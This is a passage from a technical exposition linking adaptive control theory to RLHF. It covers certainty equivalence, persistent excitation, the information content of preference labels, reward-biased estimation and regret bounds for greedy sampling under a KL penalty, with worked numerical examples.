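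Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, had already described what such a learner does find out. Their system moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend on the action and on an unknown parameter from a finite set. The controller computes the maximum likelihood estimate and applies the control law assigned to it. They proved that the estimate converges to a value θ∞ with

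p(next state | state, action; θ∞) = p(next state | state, action; θ\*)

for the actions that the control law of θ∞ takes, where θ\* is the truth. This is closed-loop identification: the model is right about what happens under the current policy and may be wrong about everything else. Borkar and Varaiya (1982), in *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains*, took the analysis to countably many states and a continuous range of parameters.

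Mandl showed in 1974 that the estimate converges to the truth if any two candidate parameters predict different transitions for every action in every state (recounted in Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020, *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*). This condition fails even for a choice between two slot machines. Suppose machine A is known to pay out 60% of the time, and machine B pays out either 50% or 80%. If B pays 80% but a few early losses point to 50%, the learner plays A from then on, and no result from A contradicts its estimate. If B pays 50% but early wins point to 80%, the learner plays B and soon discovers the mistake. RLHF has the same asymmetry between underrated and overrated responses.

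Rothschild showed that even an optimal Bayesian player who discounts the future can fail to identify the best machine, and *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) proves this for a broad class of discounted bandit problems. In the slot machine example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the player gives B a 2% chance of being the better machine. One more play of B loses about 0.094 on average. Finding out that B is better would gain 0.2 per round, but after discounting and multiplying by 2%, that gain is worth less than 0.04, so the player is right to stop. A certainty-equivalent player, who compares only the expected payouts, stops much sooner, as soon as the chance that B is better falls below one in three.

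More unknowns can strengthen the case for not experimenting. *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* studies a problem in which all d components of the unknown gain share one measurement channel. In the problem's limiting Gaussian form, over a unit horizon, never experimenting is minimax optimal exactly when the gain's largest possible size H satisfies H⁴ ≤ d²/2. The largest H that meets this condition is about 0.84 with one component and 8.4 with a hundred.

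### Why a little noise is enough for linear systems

Certainty equivalence has worked far better on the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard test problem in control. The next state is x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, u is the input, w is noise, and the matrices A and B are unknown. The cost is quadratic in x and u. If A and B were known, the best input would be u = Kx for a fixed gain K.

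Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show that once the estimates are accurate enough, the loss from treating them as exact, relative to the optimal controller, is proportional to the square of their error. An error ten times smaller therefore causes a hundredth of the loss. They then add random noise of variance s² to the certainty-equivalent input. Over T periods the noise adds about Ts² to the total loss, or regret. It also reduces the squared estimation error to about 1/(Ts²), which contributes about 1/s² over T periods. The sum Ts² + 1/s² is smallest at s² = 1/√T, where it is 2√T. For a million periods that is 2,000 units, up to constants and logarithms. In an earlier analysis of a controller built to be robust to model error, the loss was proportional to the error itself, and the same balancing gave regret of order T^(2/3),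 or 10,000 units.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020) prove in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that cleverer exploration cannot improve the rate, refuting a conjecture that logarithmic regret was possible. The best achievable regret grows as √(d_u² d_x T), where d_u and d_x are the numbers of inputs and states, and certainty equivalence with added noise achieves it. In bandit problems, by contrast, such undirected noise gives a worse rate than careful exploration.

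Their proof uses a family of systems that are indistinguishable under the optimal gain. In a one-state example with a = 0.9 and b = 1, where the loss is the squared state plus 1.25 times the squared input, the optimal gain is −0.5 and the state follows x′ = (0.9 − 0.5)x + w = 0.4x + w. A system with a = 1 and b = 1.2 also follows x′ = 0.4x + w under that gain, so no amount of data collected with it can distinguish the two. Yet the second system's optimal gain is about −0.54. To learn which system it has, the controller must deviate from the gain that looks best, which adds to its loss.

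### When errors are invisible but harmless

Without a penalty on the input, the best gain becomes −a/b, which cancels the state completely. For a = 0.9 and b = 1, it is −0.9. From data collected under this gain, a learner cannot distinguish that system from one with a = 1.08 and b = 1.2. But the second system's best gain is also −0.9, so a learner that confuses the two still chooses the best gain.

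Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee turned this into a general condition in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (November 2026). They call a parameter error invisible if it does not change the data collected under the optimal controller, and harmless if, to second order, it does not raise the cost of the controller computed from it. Controller identifiability holds when every invisible error is harmless. Certainty equivalence then achieves expected regret of order log² T, adding no noise after a warm-up whose length grows as log T. The algorithm needs an initial stabilising controller and rough bounds on the system, and it returns to that controller if its estimates or the state look dangerous.

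They tested it on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with no penalty on the input. The pole's length determines the ratio between a push's effects on the cart and on the pole, but not how strong those effects are. When the learner was given the length, its regret over 700,000 steps fitted the log² T bound, whereas without the length regret grew visibly faster.

The condition is less useful near the point where it fails. Vignola and colleagues construct a family of systems with one unknown parameter θ between −0.05 and 0.05. At θ = 0 the optimal input is zero and reveals nothing about θ. The condition holds at every other value, but the optimal inputs shrink as θ approaches zero. For every algorithm, the worst regret over this family grows at least as fast as √T, even if θ = 0 is excluded. The constant is tiny, so with no penalty on inputs the bound is uninformative until about 44 million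 steps. Still, it shows that data can contradict a wrong estimate in principle, but too slowly to help.

### What separates the cases

These results fit the rule that a wrong estimate can persist when the actions based on it produce the same data they would produce if the estimate were correct. The error is harmful if those actions are also worse than the best ones. Certainty equivalence is safe when every harmful error leads to actions whose results contradict the estimate, and it learns quickly when they contradict it strongly.

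Sometimes the action doesn't affect what can be learned from the data. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) considers a seller who knows how strongly demand reacts to price but not how demand depends on the customer. Every price is equally informative about the customer's effect on demand, and plain certainty equivalence has regret of order log² T. If the reaction to price is also unknown, the price affects what the seller learns, and this guarantee no longer applies.

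At the other extreme, the estimate can keep the controller from using the input that would test it. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) describes a controller with two inputs that act on the same state. If the controller starts with an estimate of zero for the second input's effect, it never uses that input, so the estimate stays at zero even without unlucky noise.

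Outside circumstances can also supply the variation. In *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), a simulated retailer bids for advertising, and the best bid switches on and off with the remaining stock and time. Certainty equivalence does well because clicks keep arriving, but learning about clicks stops once the retailer settles on a bid of zero. In *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues obtain polylogarithmic regret for nonlinear systems when the optimal policy itself produces informative data about every unknown parameter, and regret of order √T when it does not.

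### Remedies and what they cost

Kumar and Becker found in 1982 that when the estimate converges to a wrong limit, it never overstates the best achievable reward. Let V(θ) be the best long-run reward if θ is true. At the limit θ∞, the estimated model correctly predicts the current policy's reward, and that policy is optimal under the model. So V(θ∞) equals the reward the policy really earns, which cannot exceed V(θ\*), the best reward achievable under the true parameter θ\*.

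Their remedy is to tilt the estimate the other way. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood alone, the controller maximises

log-likelihood(θ) + α(t)V(θ)

and then acts on the result as if it were true. Control theorists call this cost-biased or reward-biased estimation. The weight α(t) must grow without limit, but more slowly than t. In the slot-machine example, suppose early losses favour the 50% hypothesis for B by 3 units of log-likelihood. The 80% hypothesis promises 0.2 more reward per play, so it wins once α(t) exceeds 15, which happens after about 1,800 rounds if α(t) = 2 log t. The learner then tries B again. If B really pays 50%, each play supplies on average 0.22 units of evidence against the optimistic hypothesis, and about 11 such plays are enough for the first million rounds. A constant weight might never prompt another try, while a weight proportional to t could outrun the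 evidence forever.

Mete and colleagues prove that the method has regret of order log T for systems with finitely many states and actions, and in their simulations it beat two standard exploration algorithms. But their proof requires α(t) to have a coefficient above n³m/(2pΔ), where n is the number of states, m the number of actions, p the smallest nonzero transition probability, and Δ the gap between the best and second-best policies. For ten states, two actions and p = Δ = 0.1, that is 100,000, and a learner would not normally know Δ. The maximisation is also harder than ordinary fitting, because it requires finding the optimal policy for every candidate θ. For the linear-quadratic regulator, Mania and colleagues note that the related optimistic method must repeatedly solve a non-convex problem for which no efficient algorithm is known. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) applies the idea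 to deep reinforcement learning.

Forcing small deviations is simpler. Controlled-variance pricing, which den Boer and Zwart proposed in 2014, uses the certainty-equivalent price unless it is too close to the average of past prices, and then moves it away. That average is the uninformative input when the intercept and slope of demand are both unknown. If the minimum distance in period t is t^(−1/4), a forced deviation loses about t^(−1/2) in revenue, which adds up to roughly 2√T over T periods. This is about as large as the loss from the noise in Mania and colleagues' controller, and it continues to grow even when the price was already right.

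Keskin and Zeevi avoid forced deviations by basing each estimate only on recent measurements. Their decision maker holds one input until those measurements contain enough information, refits θ to them alone, and repeats with a slowly rising information requirement. Unlucky early measurements therefore stop affecting the estimate. In the example where 20% of runs had got stuck, more than 95% of runs now ended within 5% of the true value. However, the method discards data and can require long waits. Information per period is u², so an input of 0.1 has to stay in place a hundred times as long as an input of 1 to provide the same information.

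## How varied must the comparisons be to identify the reward?

With one unknown, an input u supplies u² units of information, so only its size matters. A reward model has many unknown weights, and a large input can be very informative about one combination of them but useless for another. The inputs must therefore also vary in direction.

Take the linear model y = φᵀθ + e, where θ is a vector of unknown weights and the regressor φ holds the known quantities that multiply them. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, call a sequence of regressors persistently exciting if there are a window length N and positive constants α and β such that, for every starting time j,

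αI ≼ Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ ≼ βI, summed from i = j to j + N.

The first inequality means that the smallest eigenvalue of the sum is at least α, so in every window the squared projections (vᵀφᵢ)² add up to at least α for every unit vector v. The second inequality only keeps the inputs bounded.

With two weights, the regressors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give eigenvalues of 1 and 1. The larger regressors (10, 10) and (20, 20) give 1,000 and 0, because the two quantities always change together and their weights cannot be separated. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020) lists how many directions some standard signals excite: one for a constant input, two for a sine wave, and any number for white noise.

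The smallest eigenvalue of F, the sum of φφᵀ over all the data, limits the estimate's error. If the noise has variance σ² and the experimenter fixed the regressors in advance, the least-squares error along a unit vector v has variance σ²vᵀF⁻¹v, which is at most σ² divided by that eigenvalue. Each separate window adds at least α to the eigenvalue. With σ = 1 and 1,000 windows, the standard error in the worst direction is at most 0.1 if α = 0.1, and at most 1 if α = 0.001.

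A model can fit its data well even when the data vary too little to identify the true weights. Goel and colleagues prove that in a noise-free system the prediction error goes to zero whether or not the regressors are persistently exciting. In one of their examples, the true weights are 0.4 and 1.4, and the regressor is always a multiple of (1, 1). An estimate that starts at zero approaches (0.9, 0.9), which predicts every measurement correctly but gets both weights wrong. Similarly, a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the current policy is little evidence that the model is right about directions in which that policy never varies.

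A weaker condition than persistent excitation is enough if θ is constant and old data keep their full weight. Goel and colleagues give the scalar example φₖ = 1/√(k + 1), which fails the definition because it shrinks toward zero. The sum of its squares still grows to infinity, so the estimate converges, but slowly, since the sum is only about 14 after a million measurements. The requirement that every window be informative matters once the estimator gives old data less weight.

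### The information in a preference label

In the preference model of Li and colleagues, the regressor is z, the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, and the probability that the annotator prefers the first is p = σ(zᵀθ). Differentiating the negative log-likelihood of one label y once gives (p − y)z. Differentiating it again gives p(1 − p)zzᵀ, since the slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p). The information matrix after many labels is therefore

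H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

and H does the job that F does in regression. Li and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity and show that, with high probability, the error along any direction v stays below about √d · √(vᵀH⁻¹v), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Their bound holds even when earlier labels determined which pairs came next.

Each label adds information along a single direction, so with the 4,096 features in the experiments, H can have full rank only if there are at least 4,096 comparisons.

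Excitation can vanish when the policy repeats itself. If the two responses are the same, z is zero and the label is random. If a policy gives one response 99% of the time and another 1%, two independent draws differ with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, so about 98% of the labels carry no information about the reward. More generally, the average of zzᵀ over pairs from a policy π is exactly 2V(π), where V(π) is the covariance of the features of π's responses to a prompt. As the policy narrows its output, excitation falls in proportion to this covariance.

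The other cause is lopsided pairs. At a reward gap of 5, p(1 − p) is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 for an even pair, so annotators must label about 38 times as many pairs to measure the gap equally well. The table combines the two effects for a policy with only two responses. The standard error is one over the square root of the information.

| Policy's split | Reward gap | Pairs that differ | Information from 10,000 comparisons | Standard error of the gap |
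|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 50% | 1,250 | 0.03 |
| 99/1 | 0 | 2% | 50 | 0.14 |
| 50/50 | 5 | 50% | 33 | 0.17 |
| 99/1 | 5 | 2% | 1.3 | 0.87 |

Even 0.87 is optimistic, because in the last row the annotators see about 198 pairs that differ and prefer the worse response in only 1.3 of them on average. There is roughly a one in four chance that they never prefer the worse response, in which case the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite.

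When labels almost always favour one of two responses, a few of them are still enough to show which is better. But a KL-regularised policy also depends on the size of the reward gap, because the odds it gives one response over the other are exponential in that gap.

The factors p(1 − p) and zzᵀ also tend to move in opposite directions as the responses become more different. Suppose two responses differ in one feature with weight 1. A difference of 0.1 makes the two labels almost equally likely but provides only 0.0025 units of information about the weight. A difference of 5 provides 0.17, and the maximum, about 0.44, comes at a difference of 2.4, where the annotator prefers the better response 92% of the time. Selecting close calls is therefore a poor strategy if they are close because the responses are nearly identical.

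Theorists often describe the worst case with κ, the largest possible value of 1/[p(1 − p)]. κ is about 150 if reward gaps can reach 5 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. Earlier guarantees for the maximum likelihood estimate included a factor of κ. Li and colleagues reduce this factor to √κ by weighting each pair by its own p(1 − p) instead of assuming every pair is as lopsided as the most lopsided one.

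### When excitation lapses

Feedback can remove excitation without anyone noticing. Under a constant gain, as in the linear-quadratic examples, all the parameter values along a line fit the data equally well. In Åström's simulation of a controller that always sets u = −0.2y, the estimates did not converge.

An estimate that can move along such a line without worsening the fit may drift. In the earlier one-state system with a = 0.9 and b = 1, a controller can cancel the state by playing u = −(â/b̂)x, where â and b̂ are its estimates of a and b. While it plays u = −0.9x, the data determine only â − 0.9b̂. The estimates can drift to â = 0.018 and b̂ = 0.02, and the controller still cancels the state exactly because their ratio is still 0.9.

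But now a small error can destabilize the system. If noise raises â by 0.03, the controller plays u = −2.4x, and the state flips sign and grows by half in every period. These large swings are very informative. Data from the two gains together give the equations â − 0.9b̂ = 0 and â − 2.4b̂ = −1.5, whose only solution is the true pair. The controller recovers, the state settles, and the drift can begin again. Engineers call these episodes bursting, and Goel and colleagues note that avoiding them requires persistent excitation.

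Forgetting adds a further problem. Engineers who expect θ to change often discount old data by a factor λ in each period, so the information follows

new information = λ × old information + φφᵀ.

In a direction that receives no new data, the information decays geometrically toward zero, so its inverse P, which measures the estimator's uncertainty, grows without limit. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) calls this effect "estimator wind-up".

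Wind-up makes the estimate very sensitive to noise. With φ = 1 in every period and λ = 0.99, P settles at 0.01, and a new measurement moves the estimate by 1% of the prediction error. After 1,000 periods with φ = 0, P has grown to about 230. The next measurement with φ = 1 then moves the estimate by 99.6% of the prediction error, so one noisy measurement almost entirely replaces the earlier estimate. Without forgetting (λ = 1), P would stay constant while φ = 0.

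Goel and colleagues' remedy is to forget only in directions where new information is arriving. *SIFt-RLS* (2024), a later algorithm, applies the same principle.

Training a reward model on only the latest comparisons is analogous to an extreme form of forgetting, with λ = 0 between rounds. Suppose that rudeness lowers the true reward by 3, that 5% of the reference policy's responses are rude, and that η = 2. In the first round, about 95 of 1,000 pairs contain one rude and one polite response, which is enough to learn a weight near −3. The next policy's odds of being rude fall by a factor of e⁶, to about 0.013%, so its 1,000 pairs will probably contain no rude responses. If so, a new reward model that starts with a weight of zero and trains on only these pairs will keep it at zero, and the policy after that will again be rude 5% of the time.

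This cycle resembles bursting, since the behavior has to return before the data can correct it. But a real reward model starts from a pretrained network, which may already score rude answers low, and its estimate falls back to that starting point instead of jumping around. Keeping all comparisons would stop the cycle in this example, but the model would adapt more slowly if annotators' tastes changed, and experiments would have to show whether it helps real systems. The equivalent of directional forgetting would be to keep the old comparisons of rude and polite answers until new ones replace them.

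Fitting only the latest batch can work if the batches are large enough. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, and they discard all earlier pairs in each round. They prove that the policy converges to the optimal one if the optimal policy's responses vary in every direction, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of V(π\*) is positive. The batch size in their bound is inversely proportional to that eigenvalue. In the rudeness example, the optimal policy's variance in the rudeness direction is about 0.00013, so the condition holds, but the batch size in the bound includes a factor of about 7,700.

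### Updating the reward model one label at a time

Control engineers seldom refit a model to all past data after each measurement. Recursive least squares gets the same answer with the update

θ ← θ + Pφ(y − φᵀθ),

in which the correction is the prediction error, multiplied by the regressor and by the inverse of the accumulated information.

Li and colleagues' one-pass method is the closest counterpart for preference labels. After each comparison it sets

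θ ← θ − s H̃⁻¹ (σ(zᵀθ) − y) z,

and moves θ back into the allowed set if it has left it. Here s is a step size and H̃ is the accumulated information plus a share for the current pair. Again the correction is a prediction error times a regressor times an inverse information matrix. But a logistic likelihood has no exact recursion, so the method replaces each label's loss with a quadratic approximation. It does not forget, so H only grows and wind-up cannot occur.

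The one-pass update is attractive because it takes time of order T and stores no past comparisons, whereas refitting by maximum likelihood after each of T labels takes time of order T² log T and requires storing every comparison.

Li and colleagues tested the one-pass method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using features from the model's last layer, and allowed each method 6,400 comparisons. With active selection of pairs, the one-pass method reached 70.4% accuracy in 1,489 seconds, against 69.8% in 4,982 seconds for maximum likelihood. With random pairs, it was slightly less accurate than maximum likelihood (69.0% against 69.5%). The speedup is better supported than the accuracy differences, which are about the size of the variation between runs.

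Fitting 4,096 weights to 6,400 comparisons leaves about 1.6 comparisons per weight, far too few to determine each one. The model can still predict new pairs from the same dataset accurately because that only requires learning the directions in which the dataset's responses usually differ.

The method relies on fixed features. When developers train the whole network, the features change, and information accumulated about the old weights no longer describes the new ones. H also has nearly 17 million entries, so Li and colleagues use matrix-vector products instead of storing it.

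### Which directions matter

A learner can ignore any direction in reward space that does not affect its choice. For example, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the labels nor the policy.

*Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) turns this idea into a rule for designing experiments. Close to the optimum, a parameter error Δ causes an extra loss of about ½ΔᵀMΔ, where M records how sensitive the decision is to each direction. The best experiment minimizes the average of this quantity, even if other errors stay large. Suppose one direction has sensitivity 1, another has 0.01, and there are 1,000 units of information to divide between them. An equal split gives an average loss proportional to 1/500 + 0.01/500 ≈ 0.0020. Giving the first direction 909 units and the second 91 reduces this to 0.0012. The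 paper shows that in some control problems the advantage over uniform exploration has no upper limit.

They also prove that certainty equivalence is the best way to turn collected data into a decision, provided the exploration was not degenerate. But methods that keep regret low while learning collect poor data for choosing a final controller. Together, the two results show that the weakness of certainty equivalence is in how it gathers data. *Dual Control Revisited*, a set of slides by Rantzer, makes the related point that excitation determines how accurate a feedback controller is, but only in the directions of the state that inputs can influence.

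For RLHF, M follows from the KL-regularised objective. The shortfall of the policy that is optimal for an estimated reward is 1/η times its KL divergence from the truly optimal policy π\*. For small errors this is approximately

(η/2) × the variance, over π\*'s responses, of the reward model's error,

or (η/2)ΔᵀV(π\*)Δ with linear features, so M = ηV(π\*). What the policy needs is accuracy in the directions in which the optimal policy's own responses vary. What sampling from π supplies is information in proportion to V(π).

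Coverage compares the two. Kim and colleagues define the coverage of π\* by π as the smallest number C for which

V(π\*) ≼ C · V(π).

Despite the name, a small C is good. If π splits 99/1 between two responses and π\* splits 50/50, then C = 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. If p(1 − p) is about c for most pairs, the formulas above imply that n comparisons from π leave an average shortfall of at most about ηdC/(4cn). With η = 1, d = 100, c = 0.2 and 10,000 comparisons, this bound is 0.01 for C = 1 and 0.31 for C = 25. Li and colleagues' guarantee for a fixed dataset depends on even less, because only one direction counts. Apart from constants and logarithms, its error term is √d · √(gᵀH⁻¹g), where g is the difference between the optimal policy's average features and a baseline.

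The approximation for small errors can greatly understate the shortfall when the reward model makes a large error on a rare response. Suppose π\* gives some response 0.1% of the time, η = 2, and the reward model overrates that response by 5 points. The variance formula predicts a shortfall of 0.025. But the response's odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, so the new policy gives it about 96% of the time, and the true shortfall is 3.2. Directions that the optimal policy hardly uses can therefore be ignored only after a rough check has ruled out large errors there. Sampling from the new policy provides that check, because the new policy gives the overrated response often.

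Choosing comparisons deliberately can concentrate labels on the directions that matter. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, design a scheme that targets the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. Plain on-policy sampling already does some of this. As π approaches π\*, V(π) approaches V(π\*) and C falls toward 1, so each batch is better suited to the task than the last.

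Kim and colleagues show that a learner restricted to pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to bring the parameter error below ε. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R bounds the initial error. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons for the restricted learner and about 3,900 for on-policy DPO. The bounds leave out large constants, so these counts are useful mainly for showing the scaling. The theorem also assumes that the reward is linear in known features. The first batch still has to contain about C comparisons, because its pairs come from the starting policy.

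### Learning from a fixed distribution

Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, find a much wider gap for a different kind of reward. They consider tasks such as a mathematical proof, where the second difficulty becomes apparent only after the first is solved.

In this model, a response is an infinite string of bits. The first component of the reward depends on how the string begins. A second component exists only inside a small region around the first component's best value, a third only inside a smaller region within that, and so on. The k-th component's weight is proportional to k^(−γ), with γ > 1. Observations from outside a region give no information about the component inside it.

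The reference policy picks every bit at random. If each level fixes ten more bits, a random response gets through three levels about once in a billion tries. A learner that draws all its responses from this distribution can use any estimator and output any policy, yet with n observations on M prompts and a weak KL penalty its worst-case regret is at least of order

(log(en/M))^(−(γ−1)).

This holds even if the observed rewards contain no noise. An on-policy learner that shifts its sampling toward promising beginnings achieves regret of order n^(−(γ−1)/(2γ+1)) for a fixed number of prompts, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve a faster rate. The learner visits the next region with constant probability, so it needs about k^(2γ) observations for level k instead of a number exponential in k.

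With γ = 2 and a starting point of 1,000 observations per prompt, each halving of the on-policy rate takes 32 times as much data. Halving the lower bound for fixed sampling takes about 2.7 million observations per prompt, and halving it again takes about 2 × 10¹³.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to RLHF. The learner in the theorem observes noisy numerical rewards for the beginnings of responses, whereas RLHF annotators compare whole responses. A pretrained language model is also far from uniform and may already put substantial probability on the right first steps. The result also requires the penalty to be weak. If the penalty's strength stays fixed while n grows, fixed sampling eventually improves at the same power of n as on-policy sampling, though it is worse by a factor exponential in a power of η.

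The nesting matters most. With linear features, comparing any two responses that differ in a feature helps to determine that feature's weight everywhere, so well-chosen data can replace data from the right region. Kim and colleagues use this in a sampler that takes half its pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed before training so that the comparisons provide information about every direction. The sampler reaches its target accuracy in two rounds, with a number of comparisons that does not depend on C. No such distribution helps with a nested reward, because nobody can compute in advance where the next region lies. The case for letting the data follow the policy is therefore strongest where what makes a response good can't be learned by comparing mediocre ones.

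## Does staying close to a reference policy provide enough exploration?

Comparisons sampled from the current policy become less informative as the policy narrows its output, but the KL penalty limits how far it can narrow. Even the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective is stochastic, which provides some exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this randomness can be enough. In greedy sampling, the learner samples from the policy that is optimal for its current reward estimate, with no exploration bonus.

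### How far the policy can move

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. The optimal policy for a reward function r is π_r = π_ref exp(ηr)/Z. The factor exp(ηr) then lies between 1 and e^η, and so does Z, which is the average of that factor under the reference policy. Dividing one by the other gives

e^(−η) ≤ π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ e^η.

This holds for every reward function in the range, even a badly wrong estimate. With η = 1, the policy always gives each response at least 0.37 times as often as the reference policy does, a guarantee that Keskin and Zeevi's decision maker did not have.

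### Greedy sampling and its guarantee

The algorithm is online RLHF with an update after every comparison, except that one response in each pair comes from the reference policy instead of the current policy. Each update refits the reward model to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.

Wu and colleagues show that, with high probability, the regret after T rounds is at most of order

η e^(2η) · d · log(NT),

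where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is their eluder dimension. (The theorem itself gives the factor as e^η, but the proof in the appendix yields ηe^(2η).)

The eluder dimension measures how often new data can surprise the learner. Take two candidate reward functions that nearly agree on every pair compared so far. If they can still disagree strongly about a new pair, then the old comparisons reveal little about it. Formally, the uncertainty U of a new pair satisfies

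U² = max of (disagreement on the new pair)² / (λ + sum of squared disagreements on past pairs),

where the maximum is over all pairs of candidates and λ is a small positive constant. The eluder dimension is the largest total of min{1, U²} that any sequence of T pairs can produce. For K unrelated responses it is of order K log T, but for rich classes of reward functions it can be very large.

The proof has three steps. First, the shortfall of the greedy policy is at most η times the mean squared error of the reward estimate, where the mean is taken under a policy that is optimal for some mixture of the estimated and true rewards. Second, by the likelihood-ratio bound, this mean is at most e^(2η) times the mean under the policies that generated the data. Third, maximum likelihood keeps the error on each new pair below a multiple of U, and the squares of U add up to at most d.

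Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension with a shorter argument. After t rounds, the squared errors of the estimate, averaged under each past policy and then added up, come to at most a constant times log(NT). At least one past policy must therefore have an average error of order log(NT)/t. Every policy that matters is within a factor of e^(2η) of that one, so its error is also at most e^(2η) log(NT)/t, up to constants. Adding 1/t over T rounds gives about log T, and the regret is at most of order

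η e^(2η) · log T · log(NT).

Certainty equivalence achieves a logarithmic rate here, while the best possible rate for the linear-quadratic regulator is √T, because the optimal policy in RLHF is itself random. The randomness needed for learning therefore does not count as regret, whereas adding noise to the regulator's input raises the loss above that of the optimal controller. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 1, the reference policy gives each half the time, and η = 1. The optimal policy still gives the worse response 27% of the time, so it loses an average of 0.27 in reward per round compared with always giving the better one, but its regret is zero. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that logarithmic regret on this measure need not mean the best possible regret in the ordinary sense. Wu and colleagues' regret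 also leaves out the second response in each pair, which comes from the reference policy. This omission matters in deployment but hardly matters during training.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated problem with six possible responses and five-dimensional prompts. At η = 1, greedy sampling converged at about the same rate as methods that add an uncertainty bonus, with slightly higher regret. It also converged at η = 2 and η = 3.

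### A floor under the information

The likelihood-ratio bound also gives a form of persistent excitation. (Wu and colleagues do not use the term.) The information in a comparison, p(1 − p)zzᵀ, depends on the pair of responses and not on which policy generated them, so only the probability of the pair changes between sampling schemes. If y₁ comes from the current policy and y₂ from the reference policy, then

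π(y₁ | x) π_ref(y₂ | x) ≥ e^(−η) π_ref(y₁ | x) π_ref(y₂ | x).

Multiplying by the information and summing over all pairs shows that, in every direction, the expected information per comparison is at least e^(−η) times what two reference responses would supply. If both responses come from the current policy, the factor is e^(−2η). These lower bounds hold for any current estimate. So if the reference policy's responses vary in every direction, the total information keeps growing in every direction, and the estimate cannot get stuck as it did in the examples of incomplete learning.

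| η | Floor, one response from the reference policy | Floor, both from the current policy | Factor ηe^(2η) in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2 in a billion | 4.9 billion |
| 20 | 2 in a billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |

At η = 10, the result guarantees only that about 22,000 mixed pairs supply at least as much information as one pair of reference responses. The regret bound is also weak. The shortfall in a single round can never exceed 2, and for more than two billion rounds the bound is no tighter than what that limit already implies.

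Exploration is better than these floors suggest. For two independent responses, the average of (vᵀz)² equals the variance of the first response's features along v, plus the variance of the second's, plus the squared difference between their means. A mixed pair therefore has at least half the excitation of a reference pair, because the reference response contributes its variance regardless of η. With rewards in [0, 1], p(1 − p) stays between 0.197 and 0.25, so a mixed pair provides at least 39% of the information of a reference pair. For two responses from the current policy, the same reasoning raises the floor from e^(−2η) to about 0.79e^(−η).

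The reference response thus acts as a permanent probing signal, but only where the reference policy varies. Optimising a policy strongly requires the reward model to be accurate elsewhere too. The coverage of the optimal policy by the reference policy, as Kim and colleagues define it, can be as bad as e^η, so a large η remains a problem even when half the responses come from the reference policy.

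### When only the top-ranked response counts

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that regret under the KL-regularised objective makes greedy methods look slower than they are. That measure requires the learner to get the probability of every response right. Kang instead asks how much reward is lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest.

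Suppose B is better than A by 1, the learner estimates the gap as 0.5, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and η = 5. The learner ranks B first, so its loss on Kang's measure is zero. But its policy chooses B 92% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the optimal policy, and the KL-regularised shortfall is about 0.02. Kang's measure suits a system that uses the reward model to pick among candidate answers, but a developer who deploys the trained policy itself also needs the probabilities to be right.

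On this measure, Kang proves that the total regret of greedy sampling stays bounded however long training lasts, even when both responses are drawn from the current policy. The proof relies on a uniform margin, meaning that under every candidate reward function, the best response scores higher than the second best by at least some fixed amount. Any candidate that ranks the wrong response first therefore predicts the annotators' choices measurably worse than the true reward function does. The chance that such a candidate still fits the data best after t comparisons falls exponentially in t, so the sum of these chances over all t is finite.

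This margin condition is very restrictive. Suppose one candidate ranks response A first, another ranks response B first, and the reward model can move continuously from one to the other. Somewhere on the way, two responses must tie for first place, and the margin there is zero. A reward model with continuously adjustable weights can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its settings agree on the best response, in which case there is nothing to learn. The theorem makes sense for a class with gaps, such as a finite list of candidates.

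The bound can also be very large. With pairwise comparisons, it grows at least as fast as e^(8ηB), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. This factor is about 3,000 when ηB = 1 and about 5 × 10³⁴ when ηB = 10.

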